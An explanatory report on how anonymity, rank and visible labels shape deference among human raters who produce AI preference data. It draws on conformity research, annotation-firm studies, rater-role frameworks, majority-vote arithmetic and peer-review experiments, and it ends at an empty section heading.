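# Anonymity, status and deference among human raters who provide AI training feedback

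## How ratings are collected and what raters can see of one another

Human raters judge the outputs of AI systems, usually for pay, so that developers can train or test those systems. In a typical task, a rater reads a request and two answers from a model, then records which answer is better. Developers collect large numbers of these choices and use them to adjust how the model behaves. Raters have colleagues, team leads, a client, and quality reviewers, the more senior workers who check, correct or reject their labels. A rater who knows what these people think may choose differently from one who does not. Deference means adopting someone else's judgment because of who that person is, or because many people share it, without having learned anything new about the answers.

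Managers can make deference harder by hiding names and labels, or easier by showing job titles, badges and other signs of seniority. Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned raters of AI outputs to anonymous and named conditions. Most of the evidence comes from related research on scientific peer review, expert panels, online piecework and data labelers. Whether it applies to AI feedback depends on how rating operations work and what raters can see.

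### From a comparison to a reward model

A preference label records one such choice and may also include its strength, such as "slightly better" or "much better". In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) call the label "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality. They are concerned with raters under strain and offer a hypothesis without an experiment, but their description applies equally well to a rater who has just seen a colleague's answer.

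Developers turn labels into a training signal by way of a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose ten raters compare two answers and seven prefer A. Scores of 1.85 for A and 1.00 for B fit those labels, because the difference of 0.85 gives a probability of 0.70. If two of the three dissenters then see the tally and switch to A, nine of the ten labels favor A. The gap that fits them is about 2.2, more than two and a half times as wide, even though the answers and the raters' knowledge of them have not changed.

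*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential version of the whole procedure, used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. They trained the reward model to give a high probability to the output the rater preferred in each pair. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

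The pairs from a single ranking were highly correlated. When the researchers shuffled them all together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned its training data too closely to predict new choices well, so they trained it on all the pairs from one ranking at once. The correlation also matters for deference, because a rater who moves one output from last place to first in a ranking of nine, after hearing what a team lead thinks of it, reverses eight pairs.

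According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the standard method assumes that each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference, so disagreement among raters averages out as labels accumulate. Averaging removes errors that are independent and centered on that preference, but it does not remove a shift that many raters share in the same direction.

### How operations measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

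κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. If those raters had picked the first and second output equally often, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa about 0.45. If they had all picked the first output 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.68, and the same 72.6% would give a kappa of 0.14.

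Analysts often use a weighted kappa for ordered labels, such as scores from 0 to 4, so that larger disagreements count more. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used quadratic weights for a dataset from Nvidia, so a difference of four points counted sixteen times as much as a difference of one.

An auditor cannot tell from any of these numbers whether two raters agreed because both noticed the same mistake in an answer or because one copied the other.

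### Two reasons to follow someone else

Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat others' judgments as evidence because others may know better, from normative influence, where people go along to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. Solomon Asch's experiments from the early 1950s are the classic demonstration. Participants had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after several other people, all secretly working with Asch, had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, while people who judged the lines alone almost never erred.

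Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named the two kinds of influence in 1955 and tried to separate them with a version of Asch's task. Some participants sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, so nobody could see who had given which answer. They followed the mistaken majority less often than people who sat face to face, but still did so sometimes. Anonymity had removed much of the social risk of disagreeing, but participants could still think that several other people were unlikely to all be wrong.

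That result is the reason to treat hiding names and hiding labels as separate measures, but it doesn't show how much raters conform. Asch's participants compared lines and could see the right answer, whereas a choice between two reasonable emails often has no right answer. A rater therefore has less basis for keeping to a judgment when colleagues disagree, although disagreeing with them may also feel more permissible.

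### The channels of influence

Raters can obviously influence one another through visible labels, but a rater can also learn what other people want without seeing their choices.

| Channel | What reaches the rater | How it can change a label |
|---|---|---|
| Visible labels | Colleagues' choices on the same item | A majority looks like evidence |
| Names | Who made each choice | Reputation and friendship start to count |
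| Rank | A title, badge or role | A senior person seems better informed, and riskier to contradict |
| Chat rooms | A lead's or researcher's ruling on a similar case | One ruling spreads to everyone who reads it |
| Quality review | Corrections and rejected work | Raters learn to predict the reviewer |
| Agreement scores | How often the rater departs from others | Raters guess the common answer, even with every label hidden |

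For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI. To screen candidates, the researchers labeled a set of items themselves and checked how often each candidate agreed with them on flagging sensitive text and on ranking outputs, with a soft cutoff of 75% for each. They selected candidates using anonymized data to try to keep identities out of their decisions.

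Once at work, the contractors had a good deal of contact with the researchers, who trained them, wrote detailed instructions, revised them during the project, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Presumably everyone in the room could read the answers. The researchers might explain an answer, in which case following it is ordinary learning, or they might give only a verdict, which raters might follow because the researchers' opinion counts for more.

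One comparison gives weak evidence either way about whether this contact made raters agree more. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test and kept their labels out of the training data. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. If screening and close contact had produced a lot of conformity, one would expect the screened group to agree more. But OpenAI did not assign people to the groups at random, and the groups may not have judged equally hard items.

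Ouyang and colleagues tested how much a reward model depends on the particular raters it learns from. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and evaluated them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. So most of what the models learned also applied to new raters, at least when one company had selected and instructed all the raters in the same way.

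HelpSteer2 relied much more on review. Nvidia engaged about 1,000 raters in the United States through Scale AI. They scored each answer separately for helpfulness and four other qualities, so these are ratings and not preference labels in the strict sense. At least three people rated each answer, and two more did so if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Scale AI then put every annotation through at least two human reviews and automated checks. It also removed the work of people it considered "untrusted" or whose agreement with others was consistently low. Together, Scale AI and the research team excluded roughly half of all annotations.

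Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after these improvements, and to 0.791 after the team dropped answers on which raters still differed by more than two points. Part of that rise is arithmetic, since removing labels that disagree raises agreement among the rest. Clearer guidelines probably also contributed, because Nvidia and Scale AI were settling edge cases during the same period, such as how to judge helpfulness when the request is unclear. The HelpSteer2 figures do not separate these effects. Raters who knew about the low-agreement rule may also have begun to aim for the common answer.

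A later Nvidia dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), did collect preferences. Three to five independent raters judged each pair of answers on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. For each pair, the team kept the three labels that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. Weighted kappa was 0.89, again after filtering.

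Having several people judge a pair of answers separately prevents them from influencing one another directly, but it does not make their habits independent. For the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Scale AI supplied the raters for the general, science and coding portions, and Translated supplied those for other languages. Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm verdicts, with ratings peaking at "better" for one answer or the other, while those of Translated's raters clustered around a near-tie. HelpSteer3-Preference suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave less difference between the answers. If the first explanation is right, a supplier's training can shift thousands of labels without any rater seeing a colleague's work.

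### What companies disclosed in 2026

The newer documents describe more automation and give less detail about the people. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) is a blog post about the company's quality system and partly an advertisement. AI agents check each annotation against a project's rules, while human experts handle edge cases and set the standards. Other software looks for signs that a contributor pasted in language model output or made little effort. A matching model selects which projects to offer each contributor based on their background and past work. According to the company, the laboratories it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass.

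In such a system, a program with no name or job title is often the first to check a rater's work. Raters could still learn to produce what it accepts, much as they would for a strict supervisor, if they see its results and depend on them for future work. Scale AI does not state whether raters see these results, or whether contributors can see one another's labels, names or standing. The 97% figure concerns clients' acceptance of the data, so it cannot show whether raters reached their judgments separately.

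Laboratories' own documents contain even less detail on this point. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the technical report released with the model, has a short section on crowd workers. The archive ConductAtlas reproduces a passage in which the company describes partnering with data work platforms whose workers do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic also commits to fair pay and to wellness standards in its procurement contracts, but ConductAtlas notes that the document does not specify those standards. For the earlier Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes a similarly general reference to "data-labeling services and paid contractors".

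The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), drawing on a risk report that Anthropic published in August, reports that roughly 50,000 people were on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors vetted them, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so not all of that activity was rating. With so many people spread over several vendors, what raters can see of one another may well vary, and Anthropic itself may not know in every case.

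Other developers are not obviously more open. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on public disclosure and found an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the most opaque topics. The team had rewritten many of the indicators since the previous index, so some of the fall may reflect different questions, but some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. One new indicator covers the instructions companies give data workers, but a developer could publish those in full without disclosing who sees whose labels.

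As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, public datasets typically contain the prompts, the candidate answers and the label, often with a timestamp. Identifiers for individual raters are unreliable, and records of workload, breaks and how tasks were assigned are mostly missing. An outsider cannot test for copying without knowing which rater gave which label and what that rater had already seen.

### Hierarchy inside annotation firms

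Researchers who have visited annotation firms, or interviewed their workers at length, describe daily practice more fully, although mostly for a different kind of work. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two firms, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with workers, managers and computer vision engineers. The workers labeled images and video, for example by outlining damage in photographs of cars.

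Labelers worked under reviewers, team leads, quality analysts and, at the top, the client. Miceli and colleagues found that workers more often took their doubts up this chain than discussed them with colleagues, and that they hardly ever questioned the labels themselves. One reviewer in Buenos Aires said she asked her team leader, who asked the quality analysts, who asked the client's contact person. She also recalled a project on which she had felt entirely sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she then concluded that she had been wrong all along.

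Another project seems to have given workers more to question than the outline of a dented door. A client in Bulgaria wanted them to sort faces in private photographs by sex, age band and ethnicity, with a cutoff at 65 years and a list of seven ethnic categories. The worker who managed the task found it easy and told the interviewer that everything was clear. Nobody on the team had brought him a question about it.

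These accounts show both kinds of influence. Workers and managers thought clients knew best because they understood the product, which is an informational reason to defer and often a reasonable one. They also thought whoever pays has the right to decide. Even when a potential client in Buenos Aires let the team invent its own categories for vehicles at a gas station, the quality analyst described trying to imagine what the client would value. Some workers found the freedom uncomfortable, and clear instructions from above made it easier to work quickly.

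*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) found a similar structure in India, drawing on interviews with 25 annotation workers there, as well as ten industry experts and twelve engineers and other practitioners in several countries. Quality control had three levels. An analyst checked every file, a senior analyst or team lead sampled the results, and a project manager checked again before delivery. There was about one analyst for every four or five workers. Rejected items came back the next day, and the rework did not count toward the daily target. Workers therefore had a practical reason to give the answer they expected a reviewer to accept, even if they disagreed with it.

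Alongside the official channels, workers set up WhatsApp groups that included their seniors and raised difficulties there. People who joined a project halfway through sometimes got no formal training and learned by sitting next to an experienced colleague and watching, so they saw that colleague's labels directly.

Workers' feedback to those above them rarely led to changes. One worker told Wang and colleagues that a client had rejected a batch of road images because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guideline. The worker argued that the distinction would make no difference to a car when a fence stood between the road and the grass, but his superiors dismissed this as laziness. Only one worker reported a successful suggestion, which was to add a magnifying-glass icon to the labeling tool.

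A higher rank in these Indian firms did not necessarily mean much more skill. Workers typically became quality analysts after about six months, and one did so after three. Someone who deferred to an analyst because of the title might have been deferring to a colleague with only about six months' more experience.

These findings may not fully apply to people who compare chatbot answers. Miceli and colleagues chose firms with traditional management because hierarchies would be easier to trace there, so they were likely to find them. Most of the workers in the Indian study labeled images and video for the car industry. Neither team measured how often anyone changed a label after seeing a senior person's view. Similar pressures on preference raters are still plausible, because HelpSteer2 also had layers of review and suppliers serve many kinds of project. But preference raters may be asked a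 different kind of question. For borderline cases, OpenAI told InstructGPT's evaluators to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A rater with the habits that Miceli and colleagues describe would be inclined to work out which one OpenAI would rather receive. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wanted the label to record.

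## Deciding when raters should defer

A rater who works out which answer OpenAI would like to receive is doing the job properly if OpenAI wanted its own standards applied, and badly if it wanted to learn what she would like. Following a senior colleague is right or wrong in the same way. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear which they want. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training OpenAI used for InstructGPT.)

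### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three "models" of the role raters might play. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers have no reason to keep a label they think is wrong, because its only purpose was to match their view. Coyne places InstructGPT under this model because OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with its researchers and wrote openly that it was aligning the system to those researchers' preferences. A junior rater who copies a senior colleague improves the label whenever the senior knows the designers' wishes better. But if the senior has misread those wishes, all the labels are wrong in the same way, even though agreement among raters is high.

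Under the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't, so designers make a mistake if they ignore a label merely because they disagree with it. The evidence may concern a fact or what some community believes or prefers. On a question of fact, a junior rater who copies a better-informed senior one may well give a more accurate label, but it is no longer a second opinion. On a question about a community's views, most people give evidence simply by belonging to the community. If the junior copies the senior, the labels count the senior's view twice and omit the junior's. Coyne allows that some people may be unusually good at detecting what others think, but being a team lead doesn't show that someone has this skill.

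The roles are easily mixed, as they were in Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. The company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, but it also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne regards the channel as mildly self-defeating because it diluted the workers' judgments with the researchers', though perhaps the project couldn't have run without it.

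Under the authority model, designers have a reason to follow the raters' choice even if they think it is mistaken, much as they would with a vote in a legislature. In Coyne's view, a single rater has no such authority. A group could acquire it if its members were a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consented. A rater who defers gives her share of the decision to a colleague who already has one. Legislators also follow colleagues, but a rater who follows a team lead to stay on a project is hardly exercising authority. OpenAI and Nvidia hired raters through commercial suppliers, so it is doubtful that those raters had this kind of authority at all.

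Each role calls for different wording, checks and ways of combining labels. These are mostly Coyne's recommendations:

| Purpose of the label | Wording that fits | Checks that fit | Combining several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | "Which best fits company policy?" | The designers' own answers; agreement among raters | A single winning label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | "Is this true, given what you know?" | Agreement among raters | A single winning label is usually enough |
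| Evidence about a community's views | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers | Keep the share who chose each answer |
| Exercise authority | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither agreement nor the designers' answers | Majority rule by default, subject to arguments about fairness |

Agreement between raters is a sensible check on a factual label only if they judged it separately. If one rater copies another, their agreement is a weaker check, even when copying makes the label more accurate.

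According to Coyne, some combinations of these roles don't work. Raters can't have independent authority if they can lose their jobs for departing from the designers' view. Extending the designers' judgment also usually conflicts with giving independent evidence, unless the designers want the system to respect somebody else's standard. For example, if a company's policy is to avoid whatever its users find offensive, a rater serves the company best by judging what users would think, regardless of a manager's personal taste. Coyne finds evidence and authority the easiest pair to combine, and gives the example of a jury. People have reason to accept its verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

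### A policy, a dose and a song lyric

Raters have the clearest reason to defer when they are applying a company policy. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this work prescriptive because everyone applies one belief set out in guidelines. They contrast it with descriptive work, which surveys what people believe. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, each of which marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group judged by their personal feelings, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third got only a short definition of hate speech.

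Average agreement was 93.7% with the detailed guidelines, 73.9% with personal judgment and 72.5% with the short definition. Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters, was 0.78, 0.20 and 0.15 respectively. Raters given only the definition seem to have relied on their own views. An operation that wants raters to apply a policy consistently can therefore make them much more consistent by writing detailed guidelines, without showing them a senior person's labels. It is less certain that guidelines would help as much with a choice between two long chatbot answers, since those can differ in many more ways than a tweet can be hateful.

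Guidelines never cover everything. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out that experts differ even when they apply criminal law, and asks dataset designers to confine such differences to borderline cases and to state where the border lies. When the guidelines don't settle a case, a rater should follow a ruling from someone with the authority to interpret the policy. An auditor will still want to know whether the rater applied a clause or copied a reviewer, but *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that people normally don't record which guideline they relied on for each item. Asking raters for both the clause and the label adds work, and they can pick the label first and then look for a clause that justifies it. It might help to have raters record only the clause and to derive the label from that.

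Checking whether an answer gives the correct dose of a medication is different, because the company can't make a dose safe by preferring it. Coyne treats such a check as evidence about a fact and sees no reason to think AI designers know more than their raters. Many raters won't know the dose either. If one of them is a pharmacist, it makes sense for the others to follow her, so her professional title is useful information. It is better still if she names the reference table she used, so that her colleagues can check it instead of deferring to her. If the others know nothing about dosing, it is more honest to ask only the pharmacist, or several pharmacists separately, than to collect three labels that all depend on one person's knowledge.

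Coyne gives the example of whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music. The answer depends on what a community thinks, so the aim is to measure the spread of opinion. Suppose four raters in ten object to a lyric, and three of the four drop their objection after seeing that the team lead finds it harmless. The data now show 10% of raters objecting instead of 40%, which is a measurement error even if the lead has good judgment. *Hate Speech Criteria* recommends minimizing influence on participants in such surveys.

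Treating one answer as correct can also mislead a developer who uses human ratings to test automated judges. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The standard method, which reduces several human ratings to a single "gold" answer for each item, selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their own method selected. This is partly because raters often consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable but have to choose one, and people and language models may break such ties differently. A rater who finds both answers reasonable presumably needs very little pressure to side with the team lead.

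Surveying a community properly is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of people per item, and mention one study that collected ratings from 641 people but covered only 15 examples. Three raters per item won't reveal much about community standards, even if they are anonymous. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) addresses the choice between rating more items and having more people rate each one.

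### Splitting one judgment into several

Real answers often raise several of these questions at once. A reply about a sedative might give the wrong dose, break a company rule against discussing doses, and make a joke that patients would find cruel. If a rater records only which of two replies is better, and defers to a pharmacist on that choice, she defers on the joke as well as the dose.

Coyne therefore recommends separating the dimensions and giving each its own raters, instructions, checks and method of combining labels. Changing only how labels are combined wouldn't be enough, because the trouble starts when the company selects and instructs raters. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne thinks a rater could read this as asking her to apply company policy, give her own view or report the community's, and suspects that such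 confusion partly explains why raters often agree so little.

*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) offers a way to diagnose these disagreements. Some come from vague criteria, which designers can fix with tighter definitions and tie-breaking rules. Others arise because an item involves several dimensions and needs several labels. A senior colleague's ruling would settle either kind of disagreement without revealing its cause.

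Splitting the task among separate groups of raters is expensive. Coyne acknowledges that several pipelines need more computing than one, and that at some point another pipeline isn't worth adding. Pharmacists and representative panels are expensive too. The developer must also decide how much weight to give the dose relative to the joke. Coyne replies that a single overall label already contains a hidden weighting, and that the weights can be chosen by designers, by representatives or on the basis of evidence. That is fair, but it means that splitting the task doesn't settle the hardest disagreements. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 shows that raters can score five qualities separately, which is the less expensive half of the proposal. A company that can't afford separate groups could at least ask its raters separate questions, and show them senior rulings only on the question about policy.

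### Three raters and a majority vote

For questions of fact, simple arithmetic shows when it helps to follow a senior colleague. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and a senior and two juniors decide by majority vote. Each independently picks the correct answer 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Any two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time.

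Now let each junior copy the senior on a random half of the items, deciding separately when to do so. When the senior is right, a junior is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the majority fails only if both juniors are wrong. When the senior is wrong, a junior is right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and both must be right to save the result. The majority's accuracy is

0.7 × (1 − 0.15²) + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.721

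Each junior agrees with the senior 79% of the time and with the other junior 68.5% of the time, so agreement across the three pairs averages 75.5%.

| | All judge independently | Juniors copy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 78.4% | 72.1% |
| Average agreement between two raters | 58% | 75.5% |

A manager who tracked agreement between raters would think that quality had improved a lot. Testing each rater on items with known answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a junior who copies an equally accurate rater is still right 70% of the time.

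### When the senior is good enough

Copying does less harm as the senior gets better. Let *s* be the senior's accuracy and *c* the share of items on which each junior copies. The majority sides with the senior unless both juniors oppose her, which can happen only when both have judged for themselves, with probability (1 − c)². In those cases they correct her mistakes with probability 0.49(1 − s) and wrongly overrule her with probability 0.09s. So

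accuracy of the majority = s + (1 − c)² × (0.49 − 0.58s)

The last bracket measures the value of the juniors' independence, which reaches zero at s = 0.49/0.58, or about 84.5%. Copying lowers accuracy when s is below this threshold and raises it when s is above. The threshold doesn't depend on how often the juniors copy. It equals the probability that two independent juniors are right when they agree, so copying helps only if the senior is more reliable than two juniors who agree. With a senior who is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time if everyone judges independently and 89.2% if the juniors copy half the time. The threshold falls to about 69% if the juniors are right only 60% of the time and rises to about 94% if they are right 80% of the time.

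*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the general rule behind this result. If people judge independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate method is a vote weighted in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is each person's accuracy. Someone who is right 84.5% of the time gets the same weight as two people who are each right 70% of the time. In a group with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best member should decide alone, but if the weakest improves to 65%, a simple majority does better. In another of the paper's examples, two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the best gives 90% accuracy, and a simple majority gives 87.7%. A suitably weighted vote gives 92.7%, because the weaker three break ties between the stronger two.

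A manager who knows each rater's accuracy can therefore collect separate labels and give the senior rater's label more weight afterwards. Random copying never does better than this weighting, and separate labels also record where the juniors disagreed.

The best argument for letting juniors defer is that real juniors don't copy at random. Suppose a junior is right 90% of the time on half the items and can only guess on the other half, for 70% overall. She knows when she is guessing, and copies the senior only then. If the senior is right 70% of the time on every item, the junior's accuracy rises to 80%, so deferring is rational for her. But if both juniors do this, and their difficult items are unrelated, the majority's accuracy falls to 75.9%, from 78.4% when nobody copies. Selective copying does lower the threshold at which deferring helps the group, to a senior accuracy of about 77%, so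 the senior need only be moderately better than the juniors.

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues more generally that deference need not make a group's judgment worse. Condorcet's 1785 theorem states that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. In Estlund's example, a leader who doesn't vote is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Deference raises each voter's accuracy from 55% to 60%, and the voters remain independent because one being right makes the other no more likely to be right.

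The example depends only slightly on its particular pattern of errors. If the two voters decided separately when to agree with the leader, with the same individual rates, both would be right 36.25% of the time instead of 36%. Light deference to a good leader barely reduces independence, whereas juniors who copy half of a senior's labels lose much more of it. However, *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) concludes that Condorcet's result can fail when a leader is reliable, because voters' beliefs become correlated. Both works concern voting. In larger groups of raters, the loss from correlated errors matters most when a developer trains a reward model on their labels.

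### Rank and accuracy

All of this assumes the junior knows how accurate the senior is, but a junior usually sees just a title, which in the Indian annotation firms could reflect only about six months' work. A promotion may also reward speed, or skill at predicting what reviewers accept. That skill is useful for applying a policy but much less useful for checking a dose.

Medical research suggests looking at past performance rather than job titles. Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, combined the separate judgments of chiropractors and radiologists on images of the lower spine. Majorities did better than their average member, but they beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. The researchers identified the best member of each group of three from results on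 70% of the images, without using job titles, and tested the choice on the rest. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that the pooled separate diagnoses of groups of nonspecialists were more accurate than those of individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. These cases had reference answers, which exist for a question about a dose but not for one about a song lyric.

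Deference can also make a senior rater look more accurate than she is. In the three-rater example, when everyone judges independently, each person matches the majority 79% of the time. When the juniors copy the senior half the time, she matches it about 95% of the time and each junior about 84%, although each of the three is still right on only 70% of items. A manager who used the majority as the answer key would conclude that the senior deserved her rank, and might well tell the juniors to follow her more often. To test that conclusion, the manager needs items with independently established answers. To find out whether the juniors add anything, the manager also needs labels they gave before seeing hers.

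## Collecting first judgments before showing anyone else's label

To get a rater's own judgment, an operation has to collect it before she sees anyone else's. The labeling tool hides colleagues' choices, running tallies, software suggestions and any quality reviewer's decision on the item. The rater picks the better answer and preferably also records how much better it is, how confident she is and a short reason. She can correct a slip before she submits, but the tool then locks this first label so that neither she nor a reviewer can overwrite it. The operation decides what to show her only after the label is locked. If she changes her mind, the tool stores the revised label next to the first one, with a record of what she saw in between.

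Keeping both the first and the revised label lets a manager calculate the switch rate, which is the share of first labels that raters change when allowed to revise. If the tool keeps only the latest label, the manager can't calculate this rate or tell a rater's own opinion from a reviewer's correction.

What to show raters depends on what the labels are for. A survey of a community's views needs only the first labels. Raters who apply a policy or check a fact may need a ruling or a reference table, but they can see it after giving their first label.

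None of the experiments below used preference labels that trained a reward model. The closest parallel is scientific peer review, and even there Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, describes the causal evidence as limited.

### Invented scores from anonymous referees

Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, used nearly this procedure in a real competition for medical research ideas. They recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to referee 47 short proposals. Each referee first gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8 alone. The next screen showed that score beside an invented range, such as 2–5, presented as the scores of other referees. The researchers randomly placed the range above or below the referee's own score, except that referees who had given a very high or very low score always saw a range toward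 the other end of the scale. A control group saw only their own scores again. Everyone could then revise their scores. The referees did not know one another's identities, and the prizes depended only on the first scores, so the invented ranges could not cost an applicant any money.

Referees changed their score in 47.1% of the reviews in which they saw invented scores, and in none of the 30 control reviews. The control group was small, but if referees spontaneously changed even 10% of their scores, there would be no changes in 30 reviews only about 4% of the time. All but one of the revisions moved toward the invented scores, and 87% were by a single point. One point can matter a lot when few proposals win, and the researchers calculated that only two of the six winners would still have won if the revised scores had counted.

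This was probably mostly informational influence, since an anonymous stranger can't punish anyone for disagreeing. The 47% is a rough measure of how often experts revise just because several other people seem to disagree with them. It doesn't show whether they were right to revise, because Teplitskiy and colleagues had no independent measure of the proposals' quality. They also told some referees that the scores came from life scientists in a similar area and others that they came from data scientists, but the two groups revised at almost the same rate (46.5% and 47.2%). However, this comparison varied the scorers' discipline, not their rank, and some referees may not have paid attention to the description.

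Women revised 13.9 percentage points more often than men, or 12.5 points more often after adjusting for career stage, confidence and other differences. The gap was larger in fields with fewer women, and it disappeared where women made up about 60% of the referees. The most cited 10% of referees revised about 24 points less often than the rest.

The quality of the reviews does not seem to justify these gaps. Women and men reported similar confidence, and their first scores were about equally far from the average of the other referees. That distance also had almost no relation to how highly cited a referee was. Distance from the average is a crude measure of quality, since referees who share a mistake will all be close to the average. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that referees who know nothing about the others imagine what they are like, and that a woman in a mostly male field may imagine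 people more competent than herself. Anonymity does not stop her from taking her own standing into account.

Hiding names doesn't give everyone equal weight once people can revise. The experiment's figures imply that women revised about 57% of the time and men about 43%. Suppose that raters switched preference labels at these rates, and that a woman and a man who prefer different answers each learn of the disagreement and decide separately whether to switch. The probability that only she switches is 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.32, and the probability that only he does is 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.18, so when they end up agreeing, it is on his first choice 64% of the time. If a highly cited person revises 25% of the time and a colleague 50%, which is close to what the experiment found, their agreements are on the highly cited person's choice 75% of the time.

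Real raters may switch less often than this, because switching a preference label reverses it completely, whereas most referees moved by one point on an eight-point scale. But the imbalance would remain at lower rates as long as one group switched more than the other. A manager who counts first labels avoids the imbalance, because each person's opinion then counts once.

At the ends of the scale, referees were also more likely to revise down than up. Those who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time, while those who had given very low scores raised them only 24% of the time. In the middle, where the researchers had chosen the direction at random, referees revised up and down about equally often.

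For *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) added a second competition, with 92 referees and awards of up to $50,000, and measured both whether scores moved and how far. In both competitions, referees lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. In comments from the second competition, referees who saw lower scores looked for more weaknesses, while those who saw similar or higher scores were more likely to write about their confidence in their first judgment, which may explain the difference.

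If raters behave the same way, the damage should be greatest where they score answers one at a time, as in HelpSteer2. Once raters saw each other's scores, an answer that is excellent in most respects but weak in one would lose more points than a bland answer. The effect on preference labels is less clear. Criticism that lowered raters' opinion of both answers equally would leave the choice between them unchanged, but colleagues' objections may well concern only one answer.

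### Calling one of two answers the most popular

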